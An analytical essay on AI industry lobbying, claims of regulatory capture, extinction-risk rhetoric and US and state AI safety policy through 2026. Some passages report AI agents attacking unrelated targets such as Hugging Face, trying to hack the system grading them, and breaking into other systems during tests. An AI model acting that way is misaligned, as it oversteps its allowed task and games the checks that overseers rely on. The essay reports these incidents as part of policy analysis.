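Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for industry influence in the news instead. They listed 27 patterns of capture, from lobbying and hiring former officials to breaking the law and exaggerating what AI can do. Two researchers read each of 100 articles, and the team recorded 249 instances of these patterns. In 49 of the articles, they also found narratives that justified what the companies wanted. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15). Appeals to the national interest, including talk of an AI race, came next, followed by competitiveness (12).

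In their online summary, Birhane and colleagues say all 100 articles were published around the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. According to the paper, only 75 were, all from Reuters. The researchers picked the other 25 at random from a collection they had built of articles about regulation and capture. Those 25 contain 79 of the 249 instances, or 3.2 per article, compared with 2.3 in the Reuters articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 and in 3 percent of the Reuters articles. The Reuters figures are therefore the better guide to ordinary reporting.

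Even those figures are high because of when and how the team searched. The search coincided with a summit, where ministers and chief executives make speeches about investment and national advantage, which reporters cover. The team then kept only headlines that contained words such as "summit", "antitrust", "OpenAI" or "Musk". A quiet month would probably have produced more articles about products and fewer containing complaints about rules.

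The choice of events also affects the trend. The Reuters articles contained about two instances each around the first two summits and about three around the Paris summit of early 2025. Birhane and colleagues read this growth in attempts to shape public discussion as a sign that the framing of AI is becoming more important. But the change may come from the summits' different subjects, since the British organised theirs around catastrophic risk and the French used theirs to promote investment.

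None of the 11 narratives that Birhane and colleagues describe concerns extinction, although the British summit should have been a good place to find companies using talk of catastrophe for their own ends. This is partly because they recorded narratives that justified capture, nearly all of which are arguments against regulation. They may have classified some warnings under other headings, such as hype or "ethics washing" (posing as a guardian of safety without doing much about it).

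The coding also required a good deal of judgement. Working separately, the two readers chose exactly the same patterns for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. The list of patterns is broad enough that a report of a company ignoring privacy law counts as an instance of capture, although breaking a law is different from influencing one. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their study is more useful as a catalogue of methods, and as evidence that the arguments reporters hear most often from the industry are about innovation and red tape.

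### Public positions and private ones

Many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, according to Wei and colleagues. They cite, among other reports, a June 2023 *Time* article about OpenAI and the AI Act, which imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. In documents *Time* obtained, OpenAI argued to European officials that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk. By the time the article appeared, Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency.

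The contradiction is less stark than it seems. OpenAI made its case to the Europeans in 2022, months before Altman's testimony, and Altman told senators that he wanted licences for future systems, not current ones. A company can consistently want few rules for today's models and many for later ones. Still, this position delays the burden of regulation, and OpenAI was working to narrow the most advanced AI law then under negotiation anywhere.

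The comments companies submitted on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in March 2025 are public, but they were written for officials and few voters read them. OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws. Anthropic asked the government to test powerful models for national security risks and to tighten controls on chip exports. Both appealed to American leadership in AI, and what they told officials was close to what their chief executives were saying in public.

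*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested the common fear that companies use such comments to overwhelm agencies with technical information that nobody else can match. The study used software to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments that people and organisations had sent in response to 40 federal requests about AI. For comments of the same length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. When businesses cited research of their own, 64 percent of it was preprints, which have not been through peer review, compared with 38.5 percent for universities.

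Tran and colleagues conclude that industry probably does not gain an information advantage through comments alone. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so companies may leave the detailed legal argument to their associations. The study does not follow what agencies did with the comments. Tran and colleagues summarise research on other subjects in which businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules, but they also cite Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text.

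Companies can also gain access by hiring people who already have it. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues recalled that Senator Schumer's top aide had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was then the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's closed forums on AI.

### What the companies spend on lobbying

American law requires companies to report each quarter how much they spend on federal lobbying and which subjects they lobby on, but not which side they take. The number of lobbyists working on AI more than doubled from 2022 to 2023, and industry had hired 85 percent of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record.

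The table shows what six companies spent on all federal lobbying, in millions of dollars. Most of the figures originally come from Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. The 2025 figures are taken from Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025* and from Raw Story. The figures for the first quarter of 2026 come from Tech Oversight, and those for the second quarter come from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

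| Company | 2025 | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | 7.1 | almost 6 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 16.6 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 10.1 | 2.6 | about 3 |
| Nvidia | almost 5 | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| Anthropic | under 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | almost 3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, so the 2025 figure for the company is an upper limit.

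Anthropic and OpenAI spend little on lobbying by industry standards. Together they spent about $5.8 million in the first half of 2026, while Meta spent about $13 million. Meta led again in the third quarter with $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Meta, the biggest spender, is led by Zuckerberg, who has consistently played down the risk of extinction.

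The labs' spending is growing quickly, however. Four years ago, neither lab had a federal lobbyist. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that both set spending records in the first quarter of 2026. The six companies in the table employed 307 lobbyists that quarter, according to Fortune (2026), and Issue One counted 324 in the second quarter, or roughly three for every five members of Congress.

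Two estimates of third-quarter lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia disagree on the amount, though spending rose from the second quarter on either one. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the total at about $7.5 million, up 23 percent from the second quarter, while the Albanian news site 24 ore gives nearly $6 million. POGO's percentage implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but Issue One's figures for the three companies add up to $4.4 million. The differences may come from double counting, because a company's own report normally includes what it pays outside lobbying firms, and adding those firms' reports would count that money again.

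Totals like these cover all of a company's federal lobbying, including on contracts, copyright and tax. The subjects companies list are a little more informative. Axios reported that in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's lobbyists worked on issues including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and met members of both chambers and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. Amodei also raises these subjects in public, but a list of subjects can't show whether the lobbyists asked for the same things he does.

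Issue One's most specific examples of private influence concern child safety rather than extinction. It says that Meta tried to insert a clause into the Kids Online Safety Act that would have given companies complete immunity from claims about child safety and privacy. It also says that the White House intervened so that Zuckerberg and Pichai did not have to testify at a Senate hearing on child safety planned for July 2026. Issue One is an advocacy group, and its account is written from that position. But if the account is right, the hearing is a better example of nondecision-making than any that involves a speech about extinction, because senators had already scheduled the subject for discussion.

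### Money in the 2026 elections

Much larger sums went into the midterm elections. Most of the money passed through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend without limit as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. Tech Oversight put the industry's spending on them at $190 million by the spring of 2026. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, support one of the largest, Leading the Future, which opposes candidates who favour strict rules on AI.

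*Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, a *New York Post* story (Earle, 2026), reports that the company gave $40 million in two donations to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Anthropic's donations show that he was exaggerating, though opponents of regulation do seem to have had more money. The two totals are not strictly comparable, because Tech Oversight's may include some of Anthropic's money.

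The best-known contest was a Democratic primary in New York, where groups affiliated with Anthropic spent about $10 million supporting Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. Leading the Future and other groups attacked him, and he lost to Micah Lasher. One primary is weak evidence of what the money achieved, because voters had many other reasons to choose between two Democrats. The newsletter Transformer judged that the industry's groups did poorly in November's general elections and the pro-safety groups did well, but that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

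Donations show a company's position more clearly than lobbying disclosures do, because the recipients have stated what they want. But donations don't show why the company wants it. Earle reports that some members of Congress see Anthropic's campaign for safety rules as an attempt to exclude its competitors.

### The case for a business strategy

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, made the same accusation in October 2025, when he said Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. Axios reported that he also called Amodei's plan for legislation "regulatory capture" when Amodei set it out in November 2026.

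Sacks thinks that Anthropic warns of danger to get rules. Critics who want more regulation also see the warnings as a strategy, but one for avoiding rules. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that monitors automated decision-making. He argues that AI companies draw attention to enormous future dangers so that politicians neglect the harm their products do now. He compares them with the tobacco companies, which answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, and considers the AI companies' tactic new.

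Taken together, the critics' case has four premises:

1. A warning that AI could end the world advertises how powerful the product is.
2. Rules against that danger would burden new competitors more than established labs.
3. Attention to a distant danger postpones rules about present harm.
4. Executives give the warnings because of these benefits.

The advertising premise is plausible, because a company that warns its next model might help someone build a weapon also implies that the model will be very capable. But a company's value can rise without such warnings. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, written about two years after ChatGPT's release, points out that Nvidia's value had risen from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion since the release. Its chief executive was meanwhile comparing AI to a microwave oven. The premise fits a young lab better than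 Nvidia, because a start-up that sells only models and needs billions of dollars to train the next one has more reason to persuade investors that its work will change the world.

Earle quotes James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat and researcher, on competition: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, because it then has nothing new to pay for while its competitors have to catch up. Whether a rule has this effect depends on its text. A law that covers only models above a high threshold of computing power, as Amodei has proposed, would exempt most small companies. It would affect well-funded challengers, and perhaps most of all developers of open-weight models, because they can't withdraw a model after release.

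A policy that helps one company can hurt another, or even the same one. *Open (For Business)*, a paper quoted in a reader's comment beneath the Obsolete article, describes two organisations close to Microsoft lobbying in seemingly opposite directions. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, argued that regulators should leave open-source AI alone. OpenAI, then Microsoft's partner, argued that models above a certain threshold should not be open. Microsoft could have benefited from either argument.

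Kayser-Bril bases the premise about postponement on a sequence of events. Neither the US government's 2016 list of AI risks nor the European Commission's 2021 list mentioned the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the words of the extinction statement in a speech, and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Some months afterwards, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

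Von der Leyen's speech clearly took up the statement, since she used its own words. The rest of the sequence is weaker evidence. She may have wanted a lighter AI Act for economic reasons unrelated to extinction, and the reasons Birhane and colleagues found most often in the news were also economic. Yew and Judge, whose work Tran and colleagues summarise, describe a more specific mechanism, in which technical claims about AI safety steer oversight towards voluntary standards that suit the companies. This could happen even if people kept discrimination in mind, so it is compatible with the experiments in which warnings of catastrophe did not consistently distract readers.

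Kayser-Bril also treats the March 2023 call for a moratorium as a sign of bad faith, because none of the executives who signed it stopped work. This is a fair criticism of Musk, who founded xAI that year, but not of Altman, Amodei or Hassabis, who did not sign.

The claim that companies want to burden competitors is hard to combine with the claim that they want delay, because the first aim requires a strict law to pass and the second requires that none does. Different companies could have different aims, and one company could change its aim over time. But if a critic counts both a new law and the lack of one as proof of the strategy, no outcome could disprove the critic's theory.

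### Replies to the argument

Executives held these views before they had anything to sell. Altman's 2015 warning about superhuman machine intelligence came almost a year before OpenAI was formally founded. That June, while helping to set up the company, he said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". According to Obsolete, what the founders of the leading AI companies said a decade ago was probably close to what they believed at the time. These early statements are a good reply to the claim that the companies made the danger up, but a weaker reply to the claim that they use it to their advantage, because people can believe something for years and still choose to repeat it when it is profitable.

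Most heads of the largest technology companies play the danger down. When Obsolete surveyed them, Musk was the only current leader who had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was "overhyped". Andy Jassy, who succeeded him as chief executive, wrote to shareholders in 2024 about the benefits of AI without mentioning extinction. When an interviewer asked Tim Cook of Apple about extinction, he called for regulation but did not answer the question. If the warnings were good for business in general, more of these leaders would presumably give them. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind might still have their own reasons to do so, so this is evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy but does not rule out a strategy by a few labs.

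Warnings also invite regulation, which most companies would rather avoid. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Obsolete quotes, Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 to ask him to tone down his talk of AI wiping out humanity. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm by moving into AI. So at least one chief executive saw talk of extinction as a threat to his business nine years before the industry supposedly adopted it as a tactic.

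Altman's and Amodei's softer tone in 2024 supports the same conclusion. Obsolete attributes it to pressure from investors, lawyers and above all the prospect of regulation. It adds that if the companies had ever needed fear to attract money and engineers, they no longer did. Critics can reply that fear was useful while the labs were small and became a liability once they were rich, a reading that Obsolete's own wording allows for. Amodei's return to starker warnings in 2026 is harder to explain this way, since Anthropic was by then among the most valuable start-ups in history.

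An employee of a leading AI company told Obsolete that they had discussed the question privately with "basically everyone relevant" and that the concern was usually genuine. This is weak evidence, because the employee is anonymous and has an interest in thinking well of colleagues.

### Motive and effect

Knowing whether the executives are sincere would not settle whether their warnings have done harm, although their critics and defenders mostly argue about sincerity. Wei and colleagues define capture without reference to motive. An executive who sincerely fears extinction could persuade Congress to pass a licensing law that does little for safety and protects the largest labs, while a cynical one could bring about a testing rule that prevents a disaster.

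The two questions also need different evidence. Judging a warning's effect means comparing what legislators drop, add or delay after it with what they would otherwise have done, while judging the motive behind it requires private records. Kayser-Bril can say what the tobacco executives decided at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 because a record of their plans survived. No similar record has come to light for AI companies. He thinks a secret agreement is unlikely, and supposes that AI executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

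Without such records, the next best evidence is how a company responds to a particular rule that would burden it. In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which Obsolete calls the first real attempt at binding AI safety rules in the United States, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Altman and Hassabis had signed the extinction statement the year before. Their companies' opposition fits Kayser-Bril's theory that executives talk about danger and avoid rules. It fits equally well with the reply that the warnings had helped create demand for rules the companies did not want. It counts against the idea that OpenAI and Google were eager for any strict law that would keep competitors out.

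Anthropic's $40 million is a different kind of evidence because the company spent it supporting candidates who want to regulate it. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to be talking about rules only to delay them. Sacks's criticism could still be right, since a company might reasonably pay that much for a law that hurt its rivals more. Anthropic's response to a rule that would cost it more than its competitors would be a better test of its motives.

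## What became of the warnings about catastrophe in law and policy

Since 2023, the heads of the leading labs have repeatedly asked Congress for rules to prevent catastrophe, and Congress has enacted none. California and New York have passed laws on catastrophic risk, which largely make the labs' own safety policies compulsory. The White House settled for a voluntary accord in September 2026.

### Following a proposal to its final text

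Political scientists study such cases with a method called process tracing. The researcher follows a proposal from its first statement to the final text and asks at each step whether the outcome would have happened without the executives.

Some evidence can only rule an explanation out. If a senator had introduced a licensing bill before Altman ever mentioned licences, Altman could not be the source of that bill, but if Altman had mentioned them first, that would prove little. Other evidence would almost settle the question, such as an email in which a lab asks for a clause that appears word for word in the next draft. Researchers seldom find such evidence, and its absence doesn't show much because most such emails stay private. Tracing influence this way also works badly when a bill dies in committee, since there is no final text to compare with the proposal.

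### The licensing agency of 2023

Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. In September, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for legislation that included an independent body to license developers of advanced models. Hawley had argued against a new agency in May. By September he had heard Marcus, Bengio and Russell, as well as Altman, argue for stronger oversight, and the record doesn't show which of them changed his mind. The framework never became law.

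President Biden acted without Congress that October. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but not to get permission before releasing a model. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), the order built on voluntary commitments from 15 companies, which Apple later joined. Federal policy therefore started from companies' existing promises rather than the licensing that one of their chief executives had requested.

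ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that Schumer's bipartisan working group in Congress recommended in 2024 that the government spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but that little followed. Trump rescinded Biden's order soon after returning to office. By May 2025 Altman, who had been the best-known advocate of compulsory vetting before release, was telling senators that it would be disastrous.

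Altman's retreat does not explain why the licensing agency proposal failed, because Congress also fails to pass technology bills where no such retreat occurred. ABC News notes that a bipartisan bill on children's online safety has stalled repeatedly, and Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) describes a similar record on privacy and social media. The proposal might have failed even if every lab had lobbied for it. The case shows that a chief executive's proposal and a warm reception from senators are not enough to produce a law.

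Three years later, the federal government moved toward something close to licensing by another route. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported in May 2026 that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. It attributed the change to models that could find security flaws with extraordinary speed, beginning with Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had withheld from the public. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* says that a growing number of federal agencies and officials had come to share fears that Sacks once dismissed.

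A June executive order then set up a voluntary framework that gave the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. By July, the government had approved the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their wide release, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that this arrangement amounts to licensing in practice. In June, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks.

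Altman's testimony can hardly have caused this, since so much time passed and the new administration firmly rejected the idea in between. Anthropic played a larger part, because only it could reveal what Mythos could do. But it influenced officials by showing them a dangerous capability, after three years of speeches about danger had produced no such system. It did not control what they did next, as the forced withdrawal of its models shows.

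### From company policies to state law

The labs' written safety policies had a more direct effect on legislation. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar documents. Each document names some dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and describes how the company will test for them and what safeguards it will add if a model has them. ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests models and is now called METR, had helped to develop and promote the idea, so it did not come from executives alone.

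California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, made such a document mandatory. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk, what safeguards they use, how they protect model weights from theft, and who inside the company is responsible. Each company writes its own framework, so it largely chooses the commitments that the state enforces.

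The law also imposes duties that the voluntary policies could not. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and must not punish employees who disclose serious dangers. Violations can cost up to $1 million each.

The companies' documents and the state bills both define catastrophe partly by the number of victims, but they use very different numbers.

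| Text | What counts as a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 | Large-scale devastation, for example thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, among other harms |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | Death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage |
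| California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill, October 2026 | At least 50 deaths |

Legislators set a far lower threshold than Anthropic's, so they evidently did not copy it, but they kept the labs' account of where catastrophe would come from. SB 53 counts deaths only if a model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. Amodei had raised weapons and autonomous systems at a Senate hearing in July 2023, though Bengio and Russell raised them there too.

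The laws passed in California and New York kept duties to disclose but left out the stronger means of checking or stopping a company that earlier bills had included. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required safety measures and outside audits. A draft of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that clause shortly before the final vote. New York's original bill would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition of amendments that dropped the prohibition, cut the maximum fines and brought its definitions close to California's. The act kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's.

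Some law would probably have existed without the executives. State Senator Scott Wiener sponsored both California bills, campaign groups such as Encode backed them, and an expert group that Newsom convened after the veto recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Alex Bores, a computer scientist in the New York legislature, sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only when the text was nearly final, and said the bill would formalise what leading labs already did.

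The state laws are the clearest case in which something the labs wrote became binding. Without the companies' policies, legislators would have needed another template for the laws' main duty, and it might have been stricter. It is less clear that the executives' warnings created the demand for these laws, because legislators could have borrowed from the companies' policies even if they wanted the laws for other reasons.

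The definitions leave out many harms. A hiring program that rejects thousands of qualified people injures nobody as the law defines injury. Suicides linked to a chatbot would not count as a catastrophe either, because they occur one at a time. SB 53 generally treats a loss of control as a reportable incident if it causes death or bodily injury, so a developer might not have to report a model that broke into other companies' computers but hurt no one.

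### The 2026 calls to slow down

Lab employees, not chief executives, started the campaign for a slowdown in 2026. Their July petition was titled *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei echoed that title on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable (Amodei, 2026).

Amodei gave two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

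Amodei's plan had three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei also explained why he now supported a slowdown but had rejected the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023. He wrote that the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying their faults.

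*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Altman agreed within hours and that Hassabis and Musk backed the general direction. Trump did not, and two days after the essay appeared, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a hoax and, according to ABC News, dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy". Vice President JD Vance urged caution, and House Speaker Mike Johnson mostly deferred to the White House.

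The executives also agreed less than they appeared to, so legislators who wanted to do what the labs asked would have had to choose between labs. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical because they feared the talks would let the industry police itself.

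### September 29 in the Senate and at the White House

Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that on September 29 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill for an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Ted Cruz objected, saying that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and that federal standards must also deal with the patchwork of state laws.

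The objection was not a vote on the bill's merits, and Cruz was working on a bill about catastrophic risk with Amy Klobuchar and the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune. His position had softened somewhat since 2025, when he called companies foolish for supporting regulation, but the hacking incidents may have influenced him as easily as the executives.

That same day, Trump and Johnson had lunch with the heads of the leading technology companies. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Pichai, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

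The accord describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

The table compares the accord with Warner's bill and with the plan for legislation that Amodei published two months later.

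| | White House accord | Warner's bill | Amodei's November plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | An auditor for each company | A federal board, with access at least 45 days before release | Audits and evaluators working inside the labs |
| Means of control | Fixes overseen by the company's own board | Enforceable technical and security standards | Government power to block training or release |
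| Legal force | None | Binding | Binding |

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and when a reporter asked why the leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves, he said they were outstanding people. According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Amodei told reporters that how to address the risks was still under discussion.

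### Who wrote the accord

Zuckerberg reportedly pitched the AI industry pledge at a state dinner Trump gave for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*). A source told Gold (2026, *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*) that he began thinking about a pact at that dinner, the week before the pledge. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

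If these reports are right, Zuckerberg wrote the terms after spending years playing down the risk of extinction. Amodei had issued the warnings and made the more demanding proposals, but Zuckerberg had access to the president and offered something the president already wanted. Part of the text resembles Amodei's first step, since both have outsiders check a lab's work. But an auditor can visit for a few weeks and read what the company supplies, whereas the evaluators Amodei described would work inside the company continuously.

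The drafting is the strongest evidence in any of the three cases that an executive shaped the terms of federal oversight. It is weaker evidence that he changed the outcome. Trump had dismissed calls for regulation two weeks earlier, so he would probably have accepted some form of self-policing whoever drafted it. The commitments that companies made to Biden in 2023 had also set a precedent. Zuckerberg may have proposed what he knew Trump would sign, which would make this another case of the rule of anticipated reactions.

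### Anthropic's bill and the complaints about executives

In October Anthropic went beyond essays and circulated a draft federal AI safety bill. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that two provisions caused trouble. One would have preempted state AI laws, although Anthropic had broadly opposed such preemption. The company says it opposes preemption only in the absence of rigorous federal rules. The other provision drew a backlash for defining a catastrophic incident as one that causes at least 50 deaths, although similar definitions already existed in California and elsewhere. A senior Anthropic policy official then withdrew parts of the bill.

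The response to the threshold suggests that a definition can go almost unnoticed in a state law but become a liability when a company proposes it. Legislators had put the same number in SB 53. When Anthropic proposes it, the threshold can sound, out of context, as though the company thinks 49 deaths are acceptable.

Anthropic had also damaged its standing with the administration. Amodei attended the September lunch without disclosing that the company's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites. Anthropic told officials on October 8 and published a blog post soon after, on a Friday evening. One official told Curi the company had been "hiding the ball". Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete.

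By then lawmakers of both parties were complaining about AI executives, for different reasons. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei to object to his "panic-inducing commentary". John Curtis, a Utah Republican, thought the industry was failing to sell AI's value to the public and out of touch with ordinary Americans. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, said people could not trust billionaires to keep them safe. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut wanted fellow Democrats to campaign against the industry's political money and its data centres.

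Moreno wanted less alarm. Khanna wanted less deference to the people raising the alarm, so he could accept the warning and still reject the executive's proposed remedy. An executive can in this way influence the agenda without gaining any control over the law. Curi relied partly on unnamed officials and advisers, whose irritation with Anthropic may not represent Congress as a whole.

### The November proposals

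On November 30, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, several leaders spoke out again within hours of one another. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation that would include compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the labs, limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and government authority over the pace of frontier development. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. Amodei still considered a complete pause impossible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

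Altman and Brockman instead proposed a shared limit on how far AI could surpass human intelligence, with labs proving their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control. All three positions belong to the catastrophe frame, but to combine them into one bill, a legislator would have had to decide who would set the limits and who would enforce them.

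Sacks objected that Amodei's rules imposed fixed costs that large labs could absorb but developers of small, specialised models could not. This is a fair objection to a rule that covers every model, but it has less force against one limited to frontier models, which is what Amodei says he wants. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. VandeHei and Allen noted that eleven weeks after the September essay, there were no new laws and there was no real enforcement.

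Anthropic meanwhile did some of what it was asking Congress to require. It began working with embedded evaluators, delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. The company gave something up by taking these steps, so they are better evidence of commitment than another essay, but they do not bind its competitors.

### A test of executive power

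Conditions in the autumn of 2026 were unusually favourable to the executives. The heads of the leading labs agreed that development was moving too fast, most Americans told pollsters the same thing, and recent incidents had made the danger concrete. If executives could get Congress to do what they asked, they should have succeeded then. In Kingdon's terms, the problem was recognised and several solutions had been proposed, but the president and his party's leaders were not receptive.

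The failure counts heavily against the idea that lab leaders control federal AI policy, but less against the more modest claim that they shape which risks get attention. Eleven weeks is a short time to pass any major law, and an election took up much of it. Congress was paying attention even though it did not act. House Democrats held a private meeting on AI three days after Amodei's first essay, and Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing for colleagues the next day. Hawley published an article supporting compulsory testing on the day of the White House lunch.

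But the executives may not be responsible for that attention. Hawley had opened an investigation into OpenAI's hacking incident the week before, Casar's group of House Democrats had demanded sworn testimony in August, and the reports of a change at the White House date from May. Amodei cited the hacking incident as one of his two reasons for writing. The incident therefore seems to have prompted both the executives and the legislators to act.

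In August, Axios judged that alarming developments had turned the executives' manifestos from thought exercises into an urgent policy battle. The accord's wording supports this view, since it calls for companies to ensure that their models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways, as models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently done during tests.

Public backlash is another plausible cause, though it may explain the accord better than it explains the calls for a slowdown. Rugaber and colleagues describe the White House meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears, at a time when data centres faced grassroots opposition from both parties. A voluntary pact let Trump respond to voters without creating a new regulator. The evidence that campaign groups had influence is stronger in the states, where they helped to sponsor bills, than in Washington. The Future of Life Institute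 had asked for a pause in 2023, but the labs took up the idea of slowing down only after their employees had organised and their models had misbehaved.

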